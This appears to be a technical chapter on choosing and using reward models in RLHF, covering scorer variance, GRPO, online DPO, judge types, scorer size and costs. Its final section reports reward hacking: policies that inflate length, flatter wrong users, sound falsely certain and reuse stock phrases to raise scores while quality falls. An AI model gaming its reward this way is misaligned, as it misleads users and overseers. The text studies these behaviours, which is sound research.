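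Across the six scorers, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the early rise in the training reward and 0.83 with the early rise in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in true quality. The 0.83 is weaker evidence than it looks, because six scorers, one of them deliberately crippled, are too few for a precise estimate. In three similar experiments with a 1B policy, variance still predicted the training reward fairly well, but its correlation with true quality was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance mainly indicates how fast the policy will change, and accuracy is still needed for that change to improve true quality.

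Of four public scorers, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training against it raised its own ratings the most but never produced the best policy. The best scorer also depended on the policy. An 8B scorer that ranked third of the four on RewardBench worked best for a 1B Llama model after supervised fine-tuning, while the top-ranked 3B scorer worked best for the instruction-tuned Llama of the same size. Differences in variance might also help explain why mismatched lineages did harm in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

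### What group normalization changes

GRPO divides by the spread of each group's scores, which cancels any constant factor in them. With the KL penalty in the loss, ArmoRM with shrunken gaps would therefore give almost the same advantages as ArmoRM itself, and its handicap in the main experiment should nearly disappear. Razin and colleagues didn't test this. They used GRPO only to repeat the comparison of public scorers, where a scorer's variance poorly predicted the gain in quality. For a 1B Pythia policy, the scorer with the lowest variance gave the largest gain, 0.131 compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. For the fine-tuned Llama, all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, so the 8B scorer lost the lead it had under RLOO.

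These runs also sampled only two responses per prompt. In a group of two, the advantages are equal and opposite, and their size is the same for any gap between the scores. Apart from the KL penalty, GRPO then learns only from which response scored higher.

Normalization can't help when the policy rarely writes a good answer. If one response in 100 is good, 92% of groups of eight contain none, and the scorer can only rank the bad ones. Normalization also can't separate small real differences from noise. A developer can check for this before training by scoring about ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts, then rewording some responses without changing their content and scoring them again. If rewording changes a score about as much as switching to a different response does, most of the differences GRPO magnifies will be noise.

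### Online DPO

Online DPO doesn't use the size of the scores at all. In each step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, the scorer picks the better one, and the program applies the DPO loss to the new pair:

loss = −log σ(βΔ).

Here Δ is the log of the ratio between the chosen response's current probability and its probability under the starting policy, minus the same log ratio for the rejected response. If the chosen response is now 1.5 times as likely as it was under the starting policy and the rejected one is half as likely, Δ is log 1.5 − log 0.5 = log 3, or about 1.1.

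A smaller coefficient β lets the policy move further from its starting point before the push fades. The strength of the push is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ), which falls to 0.1 when βΔ reaches 2.2. That happens at Δ = 22 if β is 0.1 and at Δ = 110 if β is 0.02.

Online DPO works well with a verdict model or reasoning judge because its loss needs only the winner of each pair. GRPO would need a number for each response, such as the share of its group that it beats. Computing that share for a group of four takes six comparisons. The weakness of online DPO is that it gives the scorer's guesses between nearly equal responses as much weight as its choices of clear winners.

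### Verdict models compared with reasoning judges

Raychev and colleagues used online DPO to test which kind of judge trains better policies. Their reasoning judges had matched the 32B gold evaluator more often than the other kind on a fixed set of human-written stories. They then used both kinds to train Qwen3 policies to write stories, in eight combinations of judge and policy size.

Each step used 192 prompts, with two new stories for each. The judge compared every pair in both orders, and the program dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator compared stories from the current policy with others, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a 200-point lead to winning 76%.

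In seven of the eight settings, the best policy trained with a verdict model outperformed the best one trained with a reasoning judge. The table shows the margins.

| Policy | Judge | Verdict model's lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
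| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, and five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. Larger judges generally helped too, even when they were larger than the policy. From their peak to the end of training, policies trained with verdict models lost 60 points on average, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges.

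Further training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each checkpoint to train a policy. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. This is a single comparison, but it's a good reason to keep a few earlier checkpoints and test them in short policy-training runs.

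Nobody has established why the ranking reverses. Accuracy on human-written stories doesn't measure how well a judge handles stories from a policy that keeps changing. It also weights all mistakes equally, though some affect the policy more than others, because reversing a label changes the update by β times the gradient of Δ, whose size varies between pairs. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore change a policy in different ways. Raychev and colleagues also suggest that GRPO may teach a judge reasoning that leads to the right verdicts on familiar stories but fails on new ones, since the reward depends only on the verdict.

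Another possible explanation is that the gold evaluator, itself a Qwen3 verdict model, shares quirks with the smaller verdict models. Policies that score well because of those quirks would then also get high ratings from the gold evaluator, without their responses being any better to a reader.

A small check supports some of this suspicion. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best policies from two of the settings, on 40 prompts each. It preferred the stories from the policy trained with a verdict model in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Raychev and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and it doesn't settle which policy is better. But the gold evaluator's Elo leads in those two settings, 135 and 269, imply about 60 wins out of 80, so the second judge's preference for the verdict-trained policies was much weaker than the gold evaluator's.

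The study has other limits. It trained judges only for creative writing, where a step-by-step argument may help less than in mathematics. The two kinds of judge also differ in training method, as they did in the accuracy comparison. Each setting had only one run, so the intervals reflect variation from sampling comparisons but not variation between training runs. Highly rated policies could also write repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a verdict model opened with the same line.

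The main reason to use verdict models in online DPO is therefore that they are much faster than reasoning judges. There is no good evidence yet that a reasoning judge's explanation produces a better policy.

The team also varied β with a verdict model as the judge. The best policy reached a rating of about 380 with β at 0.1 and about 1,120 with β at 0.002, the smallest value tested. The default of 0.02 may therefore have limited the policies' ratings in the main comparison.

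### Normalizing and clipping the scores

Razin and colleagues fixed the scale of the scores before training because the strength of the KL penalty depends on it. They scored ten responses from the starting policy to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted the mean of those 5,000 scores from every later score and divided the result by their standard deviation. Haque and colleagues instead normalized the scores during training and clipped them to the range from −3 to 3. Normalizing each batch separately always makes the average zero, so the developer has to log the raw scores to see whether they are rising.

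In GRPO, an outlier score mainly distorts the advantages of the other answers in its group. If the best egg answer scored 20 instead of 2.0, its advantage would rise only from 1.63 to 1.73, the maximum for a group of four. But the advantage of the answer that scored 1.0 would drop from 0 to −0.54, close to the −0.60 of the two worst answers. The program therefore has to clip scores before it calculates the group average.

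Haque and colleagues needed several other safeguards to run PPO on policies with 70 to 410 million parameters. They used 32-bit numbers because rounding errors in bfloat16 could make the probability ratios explode in the smallest models. The program skipped any minibatch in which the average ratio exceeded 5 and restored the previous weights if an update produced invalid numbers. It also adjusted the KL penalty during the run to keep the divergence near a target. In one bug, the software froze the LoRA adapters without giving an error message, so the weights never changed even though the policy still wrote responses and the program still computed losses. Comparing the weights before and after the first few updates would catch this.

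With these measures, all 15 runs finished, but only three produced a statistically significant gain, and one made the policy significantly worse. The scorer used for training also measured these changes, so even the gains may not be real improvements. Every gain above 0.2 came from a policy that already predicted text in its domain fairly well, with a perplexity below 20. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each position.) A policy that can't yet write fluently probably needs more supervised fine-tuning first.

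### When the policy and scorer use different tokenizers

A scorer from another model family usually splits text into different tokens than the policy does. The same token ID may stand for unrelated text in the two vocabularies, so passing the policy's IDs directly to the scorer can produce meaningless scores without raising an error. The program has to turn the response back into text, remove the policy's special tokens, add the scorer's and tokenize the result again. The length limits also need checking, because a response that fits the policy's limit of 512 tokens might take 600 in the scorer's vocabulary and lose its ending if the scorer's limit is shorter than that.

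GRPO and online DPO need only one score or verdict for a whole response, so they work even when the policy and the scorer use different tokenizers. PPO is harder because its value function must make a prediction at each of the policy's tokens. If the value function starts from the scorer, and "twelve" is one token for the policy but two for the scorer, the positions don't line up. A developer can avoid this problem by starting the value function from the policy instead.

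### The scorer's share of the compute

The scorer accounts for a smaller share of compute in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because training the policy takes so much. As before, count two operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes. Training on a token takes about six, and the frozen copy of the starting policy has to read every response as well. With 100-token prompts and 300-token responses, the shares are roughly:

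| Training loop | Scorer | Scorer's share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8B policy, groups of eight | 1B scalar | 3% |
| GRPO, 8B policy, groups of eight | 8B scalar | 17% |
| Online DPO, 4B policy | 4B verdict model, both orders | 26% |
| Online DPO, 4B policy | 4B reasoning judge, both orders, 1,000 tokens each | 47% |

The reasoning judge can take up an even larger share of the running time. In PPO, a value function as large as the scorer adds about four times the scorer's compute, because it is trained as well as run.

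Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, also measured how compute was divided during GRPO training on mathematics problems. They trained a 3B policy with LoRA under fixed compute budgets. In the best runs, updating the policy took about 72% of the compute when simple rules provided the reward, and about 44% when the reward came from a 7B process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

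Wilhelm and Kao don't give the scorer's share, but it can be worked out from their formula, which counts compute for the policy and the scorer over the same tokens, in proportion to each model's size. The remaining 56% splits into about 39% for scoring and 17% for writing the responses. Simply adding the scorer's compute to the rule-based runs would produce almost exactly the same drop from 72% to 44%, so the drop isn't evidence that a policy needs fewer updates when it learns from a reward model, and they don't claim that it does.

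The extra compute made little difference to accuracy. On 500 test problems, the best policy trained with the 7B scorer answered 71.4% correctly, compared with 70.8% for the best policy trained only on whether the final answer was right.

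## How large the scorer needs to be

On benchmarks of fixed responses, a scorer with fewer than 2 billion parameters can now beat the best open 70B scorer of 2024. But when a policy trains against the scorer, making the scorer larger still seems to help, even when it is already larger than the policy.

### What small scorers can do

Liu and colleagues trained the main Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers on the same 26 million pairs, so the series shows how much a small model can learn from good data. The table compares them with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the strongest earlier open scorer. The average covers seven benchmarks. Ties is one domain of RewardBench 2, and the hard pairs are the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

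| Base model | Size | Average | RewardBench 2 | Ties | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 | 61.3 | 34.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 | 68.3 | 48.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 77.8 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 72.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 72.3 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 77.1 | 74.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 | 84.1 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
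| Llama 3.1 (INF-ORM) | 70B | 73.8 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 54.0 |

The 1.7B scorer beat the 70B one on five of the seven benchmarks, losing on the two versions of RewardBench. The 0.6B scorer beat the 70B one on three.

Most benchmark labels come from models or mechanical rules, so Liu and colleagues also compared the scorers with people's choices on a private test set. The 1.7B scorer matched 71.0% of those choices, the 4B scorer 75.6% and the 8B Llama scorer 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 74.3%.

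The 8B Llama scorer also nearly matched the models that had labelled its training data. When Liu and colleagues combined those models' votes, the panel averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the scorer. The gap was wider on the hard problems in JudgeBench, where the panel scored 87.8% and the scorer 80.0%. Training on a panel's labels may transfer its preferences more easily than its ability to solve problems.

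The effect of scorer size varies greatly by task, which the averages don't show. On RewardBench 2's math questions, the 0.6B scorer got 71.6%, slightly more than the 70B scorer's 69.9%. On Ties, where questions have several correct answers, the 0.6B scorer was 52 points behind. Within the Qwen3 series, factuality scores rose from 58.2% at 0.6B to 79.8% at 8B. The 0.6B scorer might therefore work about as well as the 70B one for choosing between solutions to math problems, but a policy trained with it on open-ended questions could learn to repeat one answer that it arbitrarily scores above equally good ones.

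Small scorers also struggle when the incorrect response is the more elaborate one. On RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the correct response is more elaborate, all four Qwen3 scorers are between 90% and 93% accurate. On the hard pairs, where the reverse is true, the 0.6B and 70B scorers both do little better than guessing, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Separating size from base model and data

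The 8B Llama scorer and the 70B scorer differ in training data as well as size. Liu and colleagues' results allow three rough comparisons in which mainly one thing changes:

| Change | Held fixed | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, from 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3, 26 million pairs | 70.9 | 79.3 |
| Base model, from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 | 8B, 26 million pairs | 79.3 | 85.8 |
| Data, from Skywork's earlier 80,000 pairs to the 26 million | Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.1 | 85.8 |

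The new data added about twice as many points as a thirteenfold increase in model size. The gain from size also shrinks as models grow, from 2.9 points per doubling between 0.6B and 1.7B to 1.5 between 4B and 8B. The last two rows should be read with some caution, because Land and Bikel's audit found that the 8B Llama scorer agreed unusually often with benchmark labels that look wrong.

A good base model can make up for a large difference in size. Liu and colleagues also trained scorers from other model families on their curated data. One built on Google's 1B Gemma 3 averaged 76.3, slightly more than one built on the 7B Qwen2.5, which averaged 75.4.

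Reward models larger than 8B score modestly higher on benchmarks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's account of training a family of reasoning models, compares scalar reward models built from four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct and trained on about 82,000 preference pairs. RewardBench scores were 92.0 at 7B, 93.2 at 14B, 93.6 at 32B and 95.2 at 72B.

Malik and colleagues built two scorers on Llama 3.1 Instruct, one at 8B and one at 70B. The 8B scorer got 72.8 on RewardBench 2 and the 70B got 76.1, although the two may also differ in data or training settings. The larger one was 12 points better on Ties, 8 on math and 7 on factuality, but 4 points worse on Focus.

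Details of the set-up can outweigh these differences. Wang and colleagues built a 14B scorer on Qwen3 that got 91.7 on RewardBench, less than their 7B scorer built on Qwen2.5. When they used the chat format for Qwen3's reasoning mode, the 14B scorer got only 46.4. A scorer that started from a 72B model already trained on about 15 million preference pairs was ahead early in training, but finished a point behind one that started from the ordinary 72B model.

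Good data can make up for size in reinforcement learning too. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with several scorers and averaged the results of four chat tests:

| Scorer | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

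The new 4B scorer produced better policies than an older scorer almost seven times its size. The 8B Llama scorer did best even for the Qwen policy, so a difference in lineage between scorer and policy did no obvious harm here, unlike in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs.

### One policy trained with scorers from 7B to 72B

To test how scorer size affects reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning policy with each of their scorers, using the same GRPO recipe. They tested the policies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts on which a language model compares each response with a baseline model's. They reported results with and without style control, an adjustment meant to remove the effect of length and formatting.

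The 7B and 72B scorers differed by only three points on RewardBench, but the 72B scorer produced the best policy with style control. The policy trained with the 7B scorer did much better without style control than with it. Training with the 7B scorer tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B scorer.

Effects on other skills were smaller. The policy trained with the 72B scorer was about 3% more accurate on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, or roughly one more problem solved out of 30. Wang and colleagues report that differences in code were within 1%, although in their caption to the same results they describe a noticeable drop with smaller scorers.

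The 7B scorer also needed more safeguards. Wang and colleagues added them one at a time and reported the best checkpoint before each run collapsed:

| Safeguards with the 7B scorer | Steps | ArenaHard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged within each response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Both, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

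The second safeguard is the original GRPO loss, which can favour long answers when they are bad. Here it curbed length, probably because the 7B scorer was giving long answers high scores. A loss that counts every token in the batch equally would give a long, high-scoring answer more total weight than a short one.

To bound the rewards, the program normalized each score within its group and compressed the result to between −1 and 1. A normalized score of 1 becomes 0.76, and a score of 3 becomes 0.995. This let training run for another 400 steps and raised the plain ArenaHard score by 2.1 points. But the style-controlled score fell by 0.8, so the extra training may have improved the policy's style more than its substance.

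With the 72B scorer and an 8B policy, the three safeguards were unnecessary. Removing all of them changed the style-controlled score from 89.1 to 89.4. NVIDIA used the 72B scorer to train its final 8B and 14B models, so the scorer was five to nine times the size of the policy.

### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues found a similar advantage for larger judges in creative writing. They used online DPO to train a 4B policy with verdict models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The policy's five best checkpoints averaged 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630 Elo, respectively. The gap between the 4B and 14B judges' results corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. With reasoning judges, results improved less regularly with size, and the 8B judge produced a slightly higher Elo than the 14B judge (1,488 versus 1,437).

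The team fitted a formula to its 16 main runs, relating the rating to the logarithms of policy size and judge size. Each doubling of a verdict model's size was associated with about 136 more points, and each doubling of the policy's size with about 176 more. For reasoning judges, the figures were 116 and 119. Raychev and colleagues present these numbers as a description of their runs, not a law that predicts new ones. The formula has six coefficients, and each setting had only one run. Once the judge was larger than the policy, increasing its size further helped less than the formula suggests. Going from a 4B to a 14B verdict model added about 90 points per doubling.

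It isn't clear how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge. With 12 billion in total and a verdict model as judge, an 8B policy with a 4B judge scored 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4B policy with an 8B judge. With reasoning judges, the 8B policy scored lower than the 4B policy, at 1,402 compared with 1,488. This may be because larger policies exploit a reasoning judge's mistakes sooner. When trained with the same 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320.

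Equal totals don't mean equal costs, however, because a developer uses the judge only during training but runs the policy for every answer.

Training the judge also mattered a great deal. In a separate set of comparisons, a 4B policy peaked at 961 Elo with a trained 4B verdict model and at 476 with the same verdict model untrained. That difference is about three times the gap between the 4B and 14B judges, though ratings from separate sets of comparisons are only roughly comparable.

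These results may exaggerate the benefit of size, because larger Qwen3 judges may share more of the gold evaluator's quirks.

### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

The benchmark results that favour small scorers compare new models with old ones. Liu and colleagues didn't train a 70B scorer on their 26 million pairs because it would have been expensive to train and impractical to deploy. Their results show that better data can make up for a tenfold difference in size, but a larger scorer trained on the same data might have done even better.

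Wang and colleagues trained their 7B scorer on only about 82,000 pairs, and more or better data might have made its scores less dependent on response length. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, Skywork's 8B Llama scorer improved from 49.3% with its earlier data to 86.5% with the new data. Increasing the size of the Qwen3 scorers from 0.6B to 8B added only 15 points. Some of the improvement from new data may reflect how the benchmark was labelled, but it suggests that a small scorer's tendency to reward style comes partly from its training data. None of these studies repeated the 7B-to-72B training comparison with Skywork's curated data.

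Reinforcement learning also changes which of the scorer's mistakes matter. A benchmark weights each kind of mistake by how often it occurs in a fixed set of responses. During training, the policy produces more of whatever scores well, so a mistake that affects 3% of benchmark pairs can come to affect most of the policy's responses. Two scorers that are a few points apart on RewardBench can therefore perform very differently in a long training run. Choosing the best of 16 responses selects for the scorer's mistakes much less strongly, so the benchmark evidence for small scorers is more relevant there.

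### What recent training recipes use

Published recipes from late 2025 and 2026 still use small scorers for general chat and narrow subjects, but they often use large judges, rubrics or rules for other tasks. Most of these recipes come from open projects and research groups, so they provide little evidence of how the leading labs train their closed models.

Among the open recipes, Rufus-Air used an 8B Skywork scorer, while Yuan and colleagues used scorers of 0.6B and 4B for cultural norms. Small scorers are also common in research on how training fails. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) paired each policy of 1 to 3 billion parameters with a scorer of the same size. It used an 8B Skywork scorer as the gold evaluator for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones, because the gold evaluator has to be stronger than the scorer it checks.

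NVIDIA's recipe used its 72B scorer only for helpfulness, harmlessness and general preferences. Later stages used rules to check mathematics and tests to check competitive programming. Wang and colleagues removed math prompts from the scorer's stage after finding that these prompts lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2%.

When a reference answer exists, a simpler reward can do almost as well as a large model. To train a 14B model to repair software, Wang and colleagues compared its code changes with ones written by people. The model fixed 38.8% of test issues before this training, 41.6% after training with a simple text-matching program as the reward, and 42.3% after training with a 72B model judging the similarity.

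*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) used an even smaller scorer, an embedding model with 33 million parameters. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the reward was how closely the numbers for the policy's response matched those for a human-written answer. A 7B policy trained this way won 26.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 21.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. With a different dataset, switching to an 8B embedding model raised the policy's score on a coding test from 56.7% to 62.8%, but changed its scores on five other tests by about four points or less. The embedding models had no preference training for the task, but the method needs a reference answer.

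Other projects use large general models as judges. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, combined rules with a 72B Qwen model to check whether an answer about an image had the same meaning as the correct one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a system for training research agents, has a language model grade each report from 0 to 4 on criteria written for the question. The weighted average of these grades makes up 50% of the reward, format and citations 20% each, and use of the search tool 10%.

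A rubric may also make a smaller judge more useful, because it states what a good answer needs. But *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that moderately sized models often handle complex instructions and structured output poorly. It therefore trains the judge before using it. Several frontier models grade sample responses on each criterion, and the median grade becomes the target. Training then rewards the judge for matching the targets and for formatting its output correctly.

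### Choosing a size with $50,000

Suppose a developer has $50,000 and an 8B policy, and wants to improve the policy's answers on a subject that public scorers judge badly. In their budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume that a human-verified pair costs $0.50, a model label guided by human examples costs $0.05, and an automatically filtered pair costs $0.01. Their suggested split includes all three types, but the first two use up the whole budget, leaving no money for the several million filtered pairs.

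The budget could cover 50,000 human-verified pairs for $25,000, 200,000 guided labels for $10,000 and 500,000 filtered pairs for $5,000, leaving $10,000 for computing. That makes 750,000 pairs in total. Liu and colleagues' 8B scorer overtook the older 70B one with less than half as many, 290,000, although they measured that on general benchmarks.

The table gives the estimated computing cost of three sizes of scalar reward model, counting operations as before. The estimates assume 400 tokens for each prompt and response combined, and graphics cards that cost $3 an hour and perform 150 trillion useful operations a second. The policy run has about 820,000 responses, the same number as in 800 steps of NVIDIA's recipe.

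| Scorer | Training it once | Scoring one policy run | Best-of-16 for a million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | $20 | $4 | $70 |
| 8B | $160 | $30 | $570 |
| 72B | $1,440 | $260 | $5,120 |

These figures leave out idle time and the cost of running the policy, so actual costs would be higher. Even so, labels cost far more than training any of the three scorers once. Memory is a more serious obstacle than cost to using the largest scorer. At 16 bytes per parameter, training all the weights of a 72B model takes about 1,150 gigabytes, or at least fifteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, compared with at least two for an 8B model.

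An 8B scorer is a sensible place to start, preferably one from the same model family as the policy. Trying five combinations of settings would cost about $800, compared with $7,200 at 72B. The developer can then run a short policy trial and have a gold evaluator compare answers of similar length. If the policy's answers keep getting longer without getting better, the remaining money can pay for a 72B scorer trained on the same pairs, provided the hardware is available.

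For best-of-16, training a 1B scorer is also worth another $20. If it chooses among the policy's own responses about as well as the 8B scorer does, using it instead would save about $500 per million questions.

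## When the policy exploits the scorer's errors

Every scorer overrates some responses. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring responses, so they pick out overrated ones more often than chance would. With enough optimization, scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

### How scores and quality come apart

Random error in the scores isn't enough to cause this. As with best-of-n, it makes the highest scores overestimate quality, but quality still rises with the score if both follow bell curves.

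Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a scorer that has learned to reward length and still rewards it in answers longer than any in its training data, where extra length adds nothing. In the egg example, labelers may have preferred a 60-word answer to a 20-word one, but nobody labeled a 400-word answer that included a history of the egg timer.

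Best-of-n can only pick from responses the starting policy generates. Reinforcement learning can move further from that policy because each update builds on the last. After a few hundred steps, most responses may be of a kind that was absent from the scorer's training data.

### The 2022 experiment

Measuring this with human raters would have taken too many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They optimized a 1.2B policy against each scorer, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

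Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in the gold rating. The results fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the scorer's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the scorer.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. For example, if α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 when d = 2. Best-of-n reaches this point, a KL divergence of d² = 4 nats, with about 147 samples. By d = 4, the gain has fallen back to zero. If a better scorer halves β to 0.1, the peak moves to d = 4 and the gain there doubles to 1.6. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million samples, so a developer would run out of compute long before overoptimizing.

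The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 2.7, where the gain is 1.09. The formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples and then checked it with up to 60,000. They also found several patterns that matter to anyone choosing a scorer:

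- Larger scorers had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so the extra parameters mainly delayed the decline.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than guessing. Four passes through the same pairs didn't help, but four times as many pairs did.
- A 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B one, but its gold rating peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
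- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in score. A divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't serve as a limit for the other.

The gold evaluator was right by definition, so the experiment left out the mistakes real labelers make. It also used policies from the GPT-3 era.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall outside reinforcement learning, in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate scorer to exploit. With GPT-4's win rates as the gold measure, the logarithmic curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fit about as well as the logarithmic curve, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),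 a survey, notes that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, so it can't identify anything better than the best of 2M draws. If quality follows a bell curve, that best draw is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. A KL budget of K nats also limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies. Once K is about log M, letting the policy move further adds risk but no gain that the data can support. The full formula lowers the data limit to allow for comparisons irrelevant to the prompt at hand.

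To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70B gold evaluator. The highest quality best-of-n reached grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%.

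For the 0.6B scorer, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows the square-root form. The team increased the data by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, and didn't train any policies.

### Length and style

Writing longer answers is the best-known exploit. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to the ArenaHard prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. NVIDIA's 7B scorer had a similar effect on its policy.

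Scorers can learn to prefer longer responses from ordinary data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a plain Bradley-Terry scorer on Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 pairs and found a correlation of 0.53 between score and length on RM-Bench. RM-Bench varies style independently of correctness, so quality is unlikely to explain much of this correlation.

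Newer scorers sometimes penalise length instead of rewarding it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five scorers on grade-school maths problems. Each scorer compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of 171 words, and with the same correct answer padded to 477 words. An older scorer from the OpenAssistant project could hardly tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer scorers did worse when the correct answer was padded, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length. A policy trained with such a scorer could learn to leave out steps that a reader needs.

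Formatting affects scores much as length does, and both contribute to the gap between scorers' results on RM-Bench's easy and hard pairs. To separate the two effects, a developer can compare the scores of the detailed answers with and without formatting.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether scorers prefer the writing of particular language models. For each of ten models, they measured how predictable a response was to that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the response's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every scorer had some between 0.2 and 0.4. The effect is weak on a random response, but a policy in training can gain that small reward on every response it writes.

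### Flattery, confidence and stock phrases

Fein and colleagues measured flattery using questions for which a scorer gave the right answer its highest score. They added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the right answer still scored highest.

| Scorer | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
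| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B scorer | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant scorer | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Even the best scorer abandoned its correct answer in almost a quarter of cases. The larger of the two Qwen3 models was much less easily swayed, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

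The scorers also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the scorers' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, every scorer scored the one without the hedge higher. A policy can therefore raise its score by sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

Stock phrasing is harder to detect by scoring responses. In Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of one policy's stories shared an opening line. The judge compared two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect that nearly all the others began the same way. A scalar reward model has the same limitation because it scores one response at a time.

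### Catching the decline during training

The training reward can't reveal overoptimization, because it comes from the scorer whose errors the policy is exploiting. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, a 4B reasoning judge trained a 4B policy. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales differ, so only the directions of change can be compared.

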